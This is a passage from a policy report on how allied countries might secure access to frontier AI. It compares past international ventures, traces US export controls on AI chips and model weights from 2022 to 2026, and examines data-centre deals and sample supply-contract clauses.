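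In return, the allies quickly got a working system. Early Bird, the first satellite, was launched in April 1965, less than eight months after the agreement opened for signature. Its American manufacturer, Hughes, had already built similar satellites for NASA. According to COMSAT's chronology, the system reached full global coverage in 1969, just before the Moon landing.

The allies had also insisted that the terms be temporary. The committee running Intelsat had to report on a permanent arrangement by January 1969, and the US government then had to call a conference. The resulting treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations, 1981), took effect in 1973. It tied each country's investment share to its actual use of the satellites, and no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. A decision could pass with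 two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors, regardless of their shares. The United States therefore needed three other governors on its side to block a decision that the rest wanted. Comsat's management contract was to end after six years.

Washington gave way partly because Comsat, although it could launch satellites alone, earned nothing from them unless foreign telephone authorities built ground stations and sent calls through the satellites.

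Despite their votes, the allies still depended on the United States for launches. Under the interim terms, members shared inventions from jointly funded contracts, except those that concerned launching. When France and West Germany built a satellite, Symphonie, they had to ask the United States to launch it. Washington agreed on condition that they not use the satellite commercially. Symphonie flew in December 1974. The episode helped persuade European governments to pay for the Ariane rocket, which first flew five years later.

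### Airbus

Unlike CERN and ITER, Airbus had to compete for sales with American companies that were well ahead. France and West Germany agreed in May 1969 to build its first airliner, the A300. Britain had just pulled out because it doubted the aircraft would sell, but Hawker Siddeley, the British company designing the wings, stayed in as a contractor. Britain rejoined in 1979 by buying a 20% stake.

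Governments paid for most of Airbus's early development through launch aid, loans that the manufacturers repaid from a levy on each aircraft sold. If an aircraft failed, taxpayers bore the loss. The A300 entered service in 1974, but for more than a year in the mid-1970s Airbus sold almost none. Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003, and few governments would have waited so long for a private company. Airbus also benefited from airlines that did not want to depend on Boeing.

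The A300 flew with engines designed by General Electric, so Airbus relied on the United States, its rivals' home country, for a critical part. The US government did not stop the sale, but it challenged launch aid for Airbus through trade law and in 2019 won the right to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year.

Britain made the wings for Airbus aircraft, Germany much of the fuselage and Spain part of the tail, with final assembly in Toulouse. The partners both owned the consortium and supplied it, so each had a reason to hide its true costs from the others. They merged into a single company around 2000, but the old divisions remained. In 2006 Airbus found that engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse had used different versions of the same design software, so wiring for the A380 did not fit. Deliveries slipped by about two years.

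### Galileo and the F-35

In 2001 the US Defense Department objected to Galileo, the EU's planned satellite navigation system. One of Galileo's signals would have overlapped a new American military signal, so in a war the United States could not have jammed Galileo without also jamming its own signal. European governments still released the development money in March 2002. Under a June 2004 agreement, the EU changed its signals to avoid the overlap, and both sides adopted compatible civilian signals. Europe could resist US pressure because it had its own rockets and satellite manufacturers, so the United States had little to withhold.

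A planned partnership with private investors in Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, collapsed in 2007, leaving the EU to pay for everything. Limited service started only in December 2016. By then Britain had voted to leave the EU, after contributing about £1.2 billion to Galileo. The EU shut British companies out of sensitive work, and British forces could no longer expect to use the encrypted service, though anyone in Britain can still receive the open signal. The British government considered building its own system for £3 billion to £5 billion but dropped the plan in 2020.

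Eight countries joined the United States in developing the F-35 fighter, in tiers that gave larger contributors more influence. Britain, the only top-tier partner, paid about $2 billion and helped set the aircraft's requirements. Italy and the Netherlands paid roughly $1 billion and $800 million, and the other five paid less than $200 million each. Companies competed for contracts, and no country was guaranteed a fixed share of the work. In 2009 the Pentagon said it would not give any partner, including Britain, the source code for the aircraft's software.

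Turkey planned to buy about 100 F-35s, and its factories made more than 900 parts for the jet. In July 2019 it took delivery of a Russian air-defence system that the United States feared could gather data on the F-35. The United States removed Turkey from the programme within a week, and Turkey's first finished jets stayed at an air base in Arizona. It did this even though finding other suppliers took about three years and cost the Pentagon hundreds of millions of dollars.

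### The six ventures compared

| Venture | Members | Cost | Who pays | Votes | Who gets the results | Agreement to first operation | Departure or exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 12 European states at founding | Roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year today | By national income | One per state | Everyone | 4 years (1953–57) | Spain left in 1969, returned in 1983 |
| ITER | Euratom and six countries | Tens of billions of euros | Europe 45%, others 9% each, mostly in kind | Unanimous on major matters, otherwise weighted | Members, then the public | 28 years planned (2006–34) | Britain left; Russia stayed despite sanctions |
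| Intelsat | 19 countries listed in 1964 | $200 million at first estimate | By quota, later by use | By share, capped at 40% from 1973 | Members, except launch technology | Under 1 year (1964–65) | Taiwan's government withdrew in 1976; Beijing joined in 1977 |
| Airbus | France and West Germany, then Spain and Britain | No reliable total | State loans and partner companies | Broadly by company stake | Partner companies | 5 years (1969–74) | Britain left in 1969, bought back in 1979 |
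| Galileo | EU states | Over €10 billion by 2020 | EU budget | EU voting rules | EU owns the system; open signal free to all | 14 years (2002–16) | Britain lost the encrypted service |
| F-35 | United States and 8 partners | Over $2 trillion across its lifetime | By tier, plus aircraft bought | Partners consult; the US controls | US government and contractors | 14 years (2001–15) | US removed Turkey in 2019 |

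### What carries over to AI

CERN's funding rules would suit a joint AI laboratory fairly well. Contributions based on national income are easy to defend at home, and charging latecomers more discourages countries from waiting to see whether the laboratory succeeds. Annual budgets would be riskier than they are for a physics experiment, which finishes late if it loses a year's funding, because an AI laboratory that misses a year of chip purchases may never catch up. Since a treaty could not make the US Congress pay for ITER, members would do better to pay in most of the capital at the start.

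Members of an AI consortium could not divide training as ITER's members divided construction of the reactor, because a training run produces a single set of weights and one team has to make thousands of connected decisions about it. Members could instead host the data centres that run the finished model, or supply electricity, staff and test data in their own languages. ITER's system of fixed credits would also work badly for chips, because a country could earn full credit for machines that had lost much of their value by the time they arrived. Intelsat had a better rule for contracts, which required its managers to choose the best equipment at the best price and consider national shares only when bids were otherwise comparable.

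Publishing the results is a harder choice than CERN's example suggests. If the laboratory released its model weights, every member could keep a copy, but so could rivals and attackers, and the laboratory would struggle to charge for its work. Members seeking security of supply could perhaps accept this, but not those that want a commercial venture like Airbus, with sales that repay the loans.

The times in the table are discouraging for a joint AI laboratory, because AI models fall behind within months. Only Intelsat started in under a year, and it did so by buying a design that an American company had already tested. A joint laboratory would probably have to start in a similar way, from an existing company and its staff. Airbus had decades to catch up, which no AI laboratory would have, because an airliner design stays on sale for twenty years or more.

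Intelsat is the most hopeful precedent for countries that would rather gain votes in an American system than build their own. They could copy its expiry date and its link between use and votes. But Comsat needed a foreign partner at the other end of each connection, and American AI developers do not need one to answer a request, so the allies would have to offer something else that Washington or the companies want. A joint laboratory using American chips would need export licences, so its members would lack the leverage Europe had over Galileo, when it could settle with Washington with some strength because it could launch the satellites anyway. International status would not remove the need for licences. The ITER treaty, for example, does not require members to transfer equipment or technology in breach of their own export control laws.

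The cases of Turkey and Russia suggest that the assets a member holds protect it better than the money it has contributed. A joint AI laboratory could give every member a copy of the model weights, which an expelled member would keep. The other members would have to trust it not to leak the weights, and each additional copy would give thieves another place to steal them from.

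## Export licences for chips and models, 2022 to 2026

A joint laboratory would get any export licences it needed for its American chips from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses. The bureau began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 it extended the licence requirement worldwide, including to allies. It never enforced the worldwide requirement, but it still claims the legal authority to impose it.

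### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

That claim is the foreign direct product rule, which brings some goods made entirely abroad under American export law. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation in an archive of AI laws, gives the wording for chips. The rule applies to a sufficiently powerful chip going to a listed destination if its makers used certain American technology or software, or if the factory's main equipment is a product of such technology. Every leading chip factory uses American machines or software, so a chip designed in Grenoble and made in Taiwan can need an American licence to be shipped to Warsaw.

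The bureau's list of destinations started with China. In October 2023 the bureau added other countries it considered risky, and in January 2025 it replaced the list with "worldwide". A related rule from December 2024 covers chipmaking machines built abroad. It exempts shipments from Japan and the Netherlands, which run their own controls, but not those from South Korea.

These rules would be harder to defy than President Reagan's pipeline sanctions were in 1982, because a chip factory that ignored the bureau could lose the American parts and software it needs to keep running.

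Whether a chip covered by American export law needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the buyer's parent company. If a sale needs one, the exporter applies to the bureau, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under a 1995 executive order, the departments have 30 days to give a view, disputes go up through a series of committees to the president, and the whole process should take at most 90 days. Time the US government spends seeking assurances from a foreign government does not count towards these limits, so hard cases can take much longer.

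Officials assess licence applications under a published review policy, which may presume approval unless they have a reason to refuse, or presume denial unless the applicant can justify an exception. The bureau can change this policy without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026 it moved some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One condition was that US supply remained sufficient.

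### The AI Diffusion Framework

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the strongest closed models, to any country. Officials wanted the largest training clusters and the most valuable weights to stay in places where China was unlikely to obtain them. They sorted countries into favoured allies, barred countries and everyone else, whose imports they capped.

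The favoured allies were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Their companies could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would neither pass them on to companies elsewhere nor rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. The exemption depended on ownership as well as location, so a Polish company's data centre in Berlin did not qualify. The bureau kept its presumption of denial for the barred countries, which included China and Russia.

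The capped countries included many friendly democracies. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) notes that even Switzerland was among them. Each country could import chips with a total processing performance of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. The bureau would presume approval for applications up to the cap and refuse those beyond it. A government could as much as double its cap by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips.

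Data-centre companies could escape the country cap by becoming validated operators:

- **Universal status** was open to companies from the United States and the favoured allies. They could build in capped countries, but could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the favoured group, and no more than 7% in any one capped country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home.
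- **National status** was open to companies from anywhere except the barred countries, for one country at a time. Each could install the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. The bureau set these limits to keep them about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.

Validated operators had to vet their staff, report their chips to the bureau twice a year and have no windows in their server rooms. Those with national status also had to disclose their customers, and needed an arrangement between their government and Washington. If either government ended the arrangement, the bureau could revoke that operator's status.

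The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies from the favoured allies could receive these weights under security conditions, while others faced a presumption of denial. The bureau exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best published one. But the control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American export law. If a French laboratory had trained such a model on Nvidia chips in France, it would have needed an American licence to give the weights to a Polish company. A joint laboratory that wanted to give every member a copy would also have needed a licence, unless it published the weights.

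The framework put no new limits on using a model through an API, so companies in capped countries could keep sending requests to American models. The US government cut off this kind of access in June 2026.

### What Poland could have imported

Poland was one of the capped EU states. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the main limits in numbers of chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains which purchases counted against a country's cap. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) adds that small orders needed no licence. Together they would have allowed the following:

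| Buyer in Poland | Limit, in H100 equivalents | Counts against Poland's cap? |
|---|---|---|
| One university or company making small orders | About 1,700 a year | No |
| All ordinary licensed buyers together | About 50,000 to the end of 2027, or up to 100,000 with government assurances | Yes |
| One company with national status | About 100,000 at the end of 2025, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027 | No |
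| One company with universal status | 7% of all the AI computing power it owns | No |

An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of two million H100s could therefore have put the equivalent of 140,000 in Poland. Newer chips would have used up the limits faster. Nvidia's B200 scores a little over twice as much as the H100, so the ordinary cap would have covered only about 22,000 B200s.

Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, expected the country to use less than 10% of its limit on US chip imports in 2025, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025). He said the limit would not hold back Polish AI that year or the next, but objected that arbitrary American decisions made long-term planning uncertain.

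Validated operators could not train a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in a capped country without the bureau's permission, however many chips they had there. For a country that wanted its own frontier model, this clause mattered more than the cap. Poland could have used ordinary licences instead of relying on a validated operator. If it had put all 50,000 H100s in one cluster and run them at 40% of their rated speed, it would have reached the threshold in about two months. But that would have used up the whole country's ordinary allowance, and leading American developers were already building larger clusters.

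### The objections and the withdrawal

The European Commission protested on the day the US announced the framework. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the EU as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 member states that the framework left outside the favoured group, and reports members' complaint that it divided the single market. The foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania made the same complaint in a joint statement.

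Goods move freely within the EU, but a German company that had bought chips under the exemption would have needed American permission to resell them to a Lithuanian company, or to rent that company enough computing power to train a frontier model. These restrictions, which no European government had agreed to, would have given investors a reason to choose Germany over Poland. The Polish institute PISM, in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, also expected the limits to discourage large companies based in the favoured countries from building data centres in the capped ones.

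American critics of the rule worried about losing customers. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argued in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the caps would push countries towards open models, where China is strong. Anthropic, in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), asked the new administration to keep the rule and strengthen it, mainly to stop chip smuggling to China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, saw the rule as an attempt to balance control of the technology, sales of American products and leverage in negotiations with other countries. Washington could trade a higher cap or a place among the favoured allies in those negotiations.

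On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials not to enforce the framework. It promised a formal repeal and a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The repeal took another 18 months. In the meantime, Polish buyers could again import chips without a licence, but exporters had to work out which parts of the unenforced rule still applied. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the bureau reminded them that sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere still needed a licence because that requirement predated the framework (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

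### Case-by-case approvals and export packages

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 each of Nvidia's newest chips. Exports of advanced chips to both countries had required licences since 2023.

Wider trade deals also included chips. Malaysia promised not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals to the United States, according to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*. Its companies committed to buying about $150 billion of American semiconductors, aircraft products and data-centre equipment over five years, and Malaysia got lower tariffs. About a year later the bureau still imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips for Malaysia, so a trade deal that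 doesn't cover licences evidently offers little protection against them.

In July 2025 President Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* asks groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. The department invited proposals from April to June 2026 and promised a decision within 60 days of a complete application (Federal Register, 2026).

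Foreign companies can take part. CyberScoop reports that hardware needs only 51% American content, which could allow South Korean memory or Finnish network equipment. Several American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, offer finance, though MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies* describes this support as mainly for developing countries.

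The American case for the programme is that countries which build on American chips and models will not build on Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* recommends cloud services run by American companies, particularly for countries that are not close allies. It argues that these are faster to set up and more secure than selling hardware alone, and that customers are less likely to leave. That is a drawback for a buyer worried about being cut off, because a country that owns its chips can load another model onto them, while one that rents the whole package from American companies has much less to fall back on. The packages must also comply with export controls, so a place in the programme does not replace a licence or guarantee supply.

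### The November 2026 rule on remote use

Chinese companies had found a legal way around the chip controls by renting chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to an official 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed that opinion in 2014.

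A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed the gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Sites that share work over a network count together, and the rule also applies when an operator takes on such customers after delivery.

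A Japanese or German data centre without large Chinese customers can keep buying chips without a licence. A centre with such customers must find out who ultimately owns each one and add up their use across the centre's linked sites. If it was already above the threshold when the rule took effect, it has 90 days from that date to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An allied operator could therefore lose access to new chips because of its customers, even if its own government does not object to them.

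The rule is stricter for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where advanced chips now need a licence regardless of who uses them. The bureau exempted American-owned buyers, subject to reporting requirements. An American cloud company in São Paulo can therefore expand without a licence, while its Brazilian competitor has to apply for one.

The same document formally repealed most of the Diffusion Framework, including the control on model weights, but it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. Washington could therefore restrict Poland or Japan again with a new licence requirement, without claiming new jurisdiction.

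The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. Allied officials who deal mainly with the Commerce Department may therefore not be reaching the people who write the rules.

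### What a licence is worth

A licence lets a seller ship a stated quantity to a named buyer within a limited time. It does not oblige the seller to deliver, and it does not cover later orders. Export licences normally last four years, but the Diffusion Framework set one year for advanced chips. Most allies did not need a licence at the end of 2026. This is more convenient than holding a licence but no more secure, since it depends on a regulation that the bureau can rewrite.

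The bureau can suspend or revoke a licence without notice. It can issue a new rule without consulting anyone, and Congress has exempted most of its decisions from the usual court review. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after the bureau filed it. A foreign buyer has even less recourse than the American exporter, because the exporter usually holds the licence.

Even a close ally's largest companies can lose an open-ended export authorisation. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea used to bring American equipment into their Chinese factories under such authorisations. Washington ended these in 2025 and gave the companies annual licences instead, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). Both companies kept their factories running, but they now have to reapply every year.

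Revocation would not stop chips already delivered from working. But Washington would still control their resale and could block software updates and spare parts.

World trade treaties already prohibit most export restrictions, but they make an exception for essential security interests, which the US government would use to justify almost any AI cut-off. Defence exports offer a better precedent. In December 2023 Congress directed the State Department to exempt Australia and Britain from most licences for defence goods once it had certified that their export controls were comparable to US controls. The exemption began in September 2024. Australia had to tighten its export law to get it, and the United States kept a list of technologies that still need a licence.

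Congress could pass a similar law for AI chips and models, probably on condition that the allies guarded them to American standards. The law would protect the allies better than a president's promise, but a later Congress could repeal it. A treaty would carry the same risk, because a later statute can override it in American law. If the law limited only the bureau, the president could still impose a ban using separate emergency powers over foreign commerce. The allies could more realistically ask for a guaranteed notice period during which existing services had to continue. Six months would give a hospital time to move to another model, and Washington could agree to it without giving up its right to refuse later sales.

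## Data centres and supply contracts in exchange for access, 2025 and 2026

A government can also negotiate notice periods and guaranteed supply with the developer itself. In return, it can offer money, or the land, electricity and quick permits that data-centre builders are short of. Several governments made deals along these lines in 2025 and 2026, but none of the main published texts guarantees access to a frontier model. By the end of 2026, OpenAI had paused one of its two data-centre projects in European democracies and failed to agree terms for the other.

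### The UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal at Chequers on 18 September 2025. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, they intend to do joint AI research, give scientists access to public computing facilities, and promote exports of chips, data centres and models. Their AI testing institutes would work together more closely. The deal creates no legal obligations and commits no money, and either government can leave with 180 days' notice.

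The memorandum takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal, so a dispute about food standards can hold up cooperation on AI. Cooperation stalled within three months. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, attributes this to disputes over American farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes. Talks restarted in February 2026 but stalled again over online safety rules and digital taxes. Britain's digital services tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. In August, after President Trump threatened a 100% tariff, the government signalled that it might reconsider the tax, as Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. Britain could therefore give up tax revenue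 to revive the memorandum, which doesn't promise it access to AI.

American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal, mostly for data centres. The memorandum does not oblige them to spend it, and Kirkwood notes that some have dropped their plans. The United States signed the same kind of deal with Sweden in May 2026 (White House, *Memorandum of Understanding Between The Government of the United States of America*, 2026).

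### Stargate in Britain, Norway and the Emirates

Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building data centres, mostly with other companies' money. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore" renting up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in Britain in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. The chips would run OpenAI's models for public services, banks and national security, where it matters which country's law applies. OpenAI did not commit to keep supplying the models.

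Nscale, a British data-centre company, was to build Stargate UK. It expected to fit 23,040 chips into 50 megawatts (MW) at its planned site in Loughton, near London. At that ratio, 8,000 chips need about 17 MW and 31,000 about 67 MW. OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026 and said it would proceed when regulation and energy costs allowed, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identifies British copyright rules as part of the regulatory problem.

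Loughton was a separate project, for Microsoft's cloud service. In October 2026 Microsoft reportedly ended its contract there because of delays in connecting the site to the grid (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*, 2026). Microsoft had been the site's only publicly announced customer (Collins, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*, 2026).

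Norway offered cheap hydropower near Narvik, in the Arctic. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a 230 MW site with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and room for another 290 MW. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker would own it equally. They committed $1 billion to the first 20 MW, including $250 million of equity each, according to Converge Digest. They also promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access to computing power. Nscale said that it and Aker, as OpenAI customers, expected local access to OpenAI's models, but this would not give Norway itself a right to use them.

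OpenAI had only welcomed "the opportunity" to rent capacity and never signed an agreement. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in April to rent 30,000 chips at the site, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment. Norway will probably still get a large data centre. Aker and Nscale promised the priority access, so the promise could still hold after the change of tenant, but it covers machines and not OpenAI's models.

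The United Arab Emirates is not a democracy, but it shows how much more a host can offer. Stargate UAE is a planned cluster of 1,000 MW. At full capacity, the campus around it could use power equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to Zanon (2026), *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The Emirates can also invest in the developer. Lee (2026), *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that regional funds were discussing a share in a financing round of $20–30 billion. Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the country in March 2026 and named Stargate as a target a month later. The Emirates is now planning several smaller, fortified sites instead of a single campus, according to unnamed officials and executives cited in Stan (2026), *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*.

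Governments have also signed memoranda directly with developers. Britain signed one with Anthropic in February 2025, one with OpenAI that July and one with Google DeepMind in December. All three are statements of intent that neither side can enforce. The one with Google DeepMind comes closest to including an access clause, since it offers British scientists priority use of several models built for research. Estonia got a more concrete commitment from OpenAI, which agreed to provide ChatGPT to the country's secondary schools.

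| Agreement | Power | Money | What the host receives | Guaranteed model access? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal | None stated | None committed; companies pledged £31 billion separately | Joint research and testing | No | Talks partly revived |
| Stargate UK | About 17 MW, later 67 MW (estimated from chip numbers) | Not published | OpenAI models on local machines | No | Paused |
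| Nscale's Loughton site | 50 MW, later 90 MW | Not published | Local Microsoft cloud capacity | No | Microsoft has reportedly left |
| Stargate Norway | 230 MW, later 520 MW | $1 billion for the first 20 MW | Priority computing time for local users | No | Microsoft rents capacity instead of OpenAI |
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | About $30 billion for the wider campus | A very large local cluster | Contracts not published | Under redesign |
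| British memoranda with developers | None | None committed | Research cooperation, help with adoption | No; priority use of some science models | In place |

### Contract terms for three supply risks

Leicht argues that a government should negotiate a framework agreement with each major developer. The agreement would cover the government's own use and set minimum terms for the developer's contracts with private firms. He considers most Stargate projects too limited for this purpose because they were not designed to supply a whole economy. He identifies three risks (rising prices, rationing and a complete cut-off), each of which calls for different terms.

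A customer can resist a price rise if it can switch suppliers easily. Much of the work of switching is in adapting the software around a model, such as the instructions, tests and connections to other systems that a hospital has built up over a year. The customer should therefore own that software and test it regularly with a second supplier's model. Leicht would also avoid data-centre deals that tie a building to one developer. This flexibility was useful at Narvik, where the owners could replace OpenAI with Microsoft.

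A customer can protect itself against rationing by reserving capacity as well as buying from several suppliers. Leicht warns that exporters can always blame a technical constraint that the contract does not cover, as oil producers have done. A promise of "priority" is therefore weak. A better clause would name the machines and let an auditor check who is using them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a new 100 MW AI data centre would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, reserving 10 MW would cost about $240 million a year before any discount. Most middle powers could afford to reserve capacity for hospitals and emergency services, but not for everyone.

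The secure national data centre that Leicht suggests for defence work would survive a complete cut-off only if the government's own staff ran a copy of the model there with no outside connection. Google sells a disconnected version of its cloud that can run its Gemini models, and NATO's communications agency signed a contract for such a system in November 2025. The US government could order the supplier to stop updates and repairs, but the supplier could not switch the copy off remotely. Leicht thinks running a whole economy on independent systems in peacetime would be ruinously expensive, so most other users would have to rely on a fallback model.

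### Sample clauses and an American ban

Suppose the German government signs a five-year contract with an American developer for service from a data centre near Frankfurt. Two years later, the US government forbids the developer to serve any foreign national, with immediate effect. The clauses below are invented for illustration.

| Subject | Sample clause | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The supplier shall not raise the price of an agreed level of performance during the term. | Useless, since Germany has nothing to buy |
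| Portability | The supplier shall return the customer's data and settings in an open format within seven days of a request. | Probably works, but safer if Germany already keeps copies |
| Reserved capacity | The supplier shall keep 10 MW for the customer and, in a shortage, shall cut its own domestic customers by at least the same proportion. | Fails |
| Notice | The supplier shall give 180 days' notice before it suspends the service. | Fails, unless the order itself allows time |
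| Lawful service | If a government restricts the service, the supplier shall continue every part that remains legal and apply for permission to provide the rest. | Helps only if the order has exceptions |
| Use of the machines | If the service stops for 72 hours, the owner of the data centre shall let the customer run another model on the reserved machines. | Works if the owner is outside American control |
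| Fallback | The customer may keep and run a tested copy of a second model, which the supplier has no power to disable. | Works, with a weaker model |
| Compensation | If the service stops for any reason, a German bank shall pay the customer a year's fees from a guarantee that the supplier has funded. | Works, but provides only money |

A German court could do little to enforce the clauses that fail. It might award damages, but a developer's managers would risk prison in the United States if they wilfully broke an export ban. The choice of law still affects whether the developer owes damages. English courts generally excuse a party when performance becomes illegal in the country where it must take place, so a ban in the supplier's home country does not necessarily excuse a supplier that must provide the service in England. Developers avoid this liability with clauses like Anthropic's, which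 lets it suspend service when the law prohibits supply. A government would have to get that clause removed or pay the developer to accept the risk.

The value of the clause on using the machines depends heavily on who owns the data centre. If Amazon or Microsoft owns it, a single US order could bind both the owner and the model's developer. A German owner could respond to such an order by loading another model the same week.

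Depositing the frontier model's weights in Germany would be a stronger guarantee of access, but only if the developer does not keep the decryption key. US export rules treat releasing a key much like exporting the software it unlocks, so a ban on exporting the model would also cover the key. If Germany holds the key from the start, it can run the model after a ban, but it could also copy the model at any time. Few developers would accept that risk unless the weights were kept in a guarded facility.

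### The obsolescing bargain

The American economist Raymond Vernon set out the theory of the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a mining company digs, it can go elsewhere, so the host government offers low taxes and generous terms. Once the company has paid for shafts and railways, it cannot take them away. The original bargain becomes obsolete because the host can now raise taxes or demand a share of the business, and the company will accept much worse terms before it abandons the mine.

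In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht applies similar reasoning to AI, suggesting that a host could threaten to shut down a developer's local data centre if the developer breaks its supply contract. He adds that a group of countries able to take 10% of the world's inference capacity offline could push up prices everywhere, as oil producers with small market shares have done.

An investment in a data centre loses value faster than one in a mine. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost, and they assume in their model that chips are replaced every four years. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, with $800 million going to equipment that loses its value evenly over four years and the rest to a building that lasts twenty. The company has $790 million at stake after one year, $370 million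 after three, and $160 million after four. At that point the host needs the company to spend another $800 million on new chips, so the company can bargain almost as freely as it did at the start.

This calculation leaves out the grid connection, which does not age and may be worth far more than it cost. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs a 100 MW American data centre about $550 million. A company that gave up a connected site could wait two or three years for another. The host's lasting asset is the power supply, so the host would do better to attach its conditions to the supply than to the building. For instance, it could review a site's power allocation every four years and renew it only if local users still had the promised service. Investors would dislike this, and some would build elsewhere.

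Hosting a data centre also gives a country leverage only over the companies that have invested in it. At Narvik those were Nscale and Aker. OpenAI had no fixed investment there, so Norway had no leverage over it when it withdrew. A developer that rents its computing power can usually leave a country when the lease ends, while the landlord, often a local company, bears the loss.

A host that seized a data centre would get the machines but not a continuing supply of models. The mine in Vernon's theory still holds its ore after the company leaves, whereas a model held abroad is closer to the technology that a multinational keeps supplying to its foreign factories. The evidence for Vernon's theory is weaker in such cases. In 1987 the political scientist Stephen Kobrin tested it on manufacturing in developing countries and did not find that bargains generally became obsolete. Parent companies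 protected themselves by continuing to bring in new technology.

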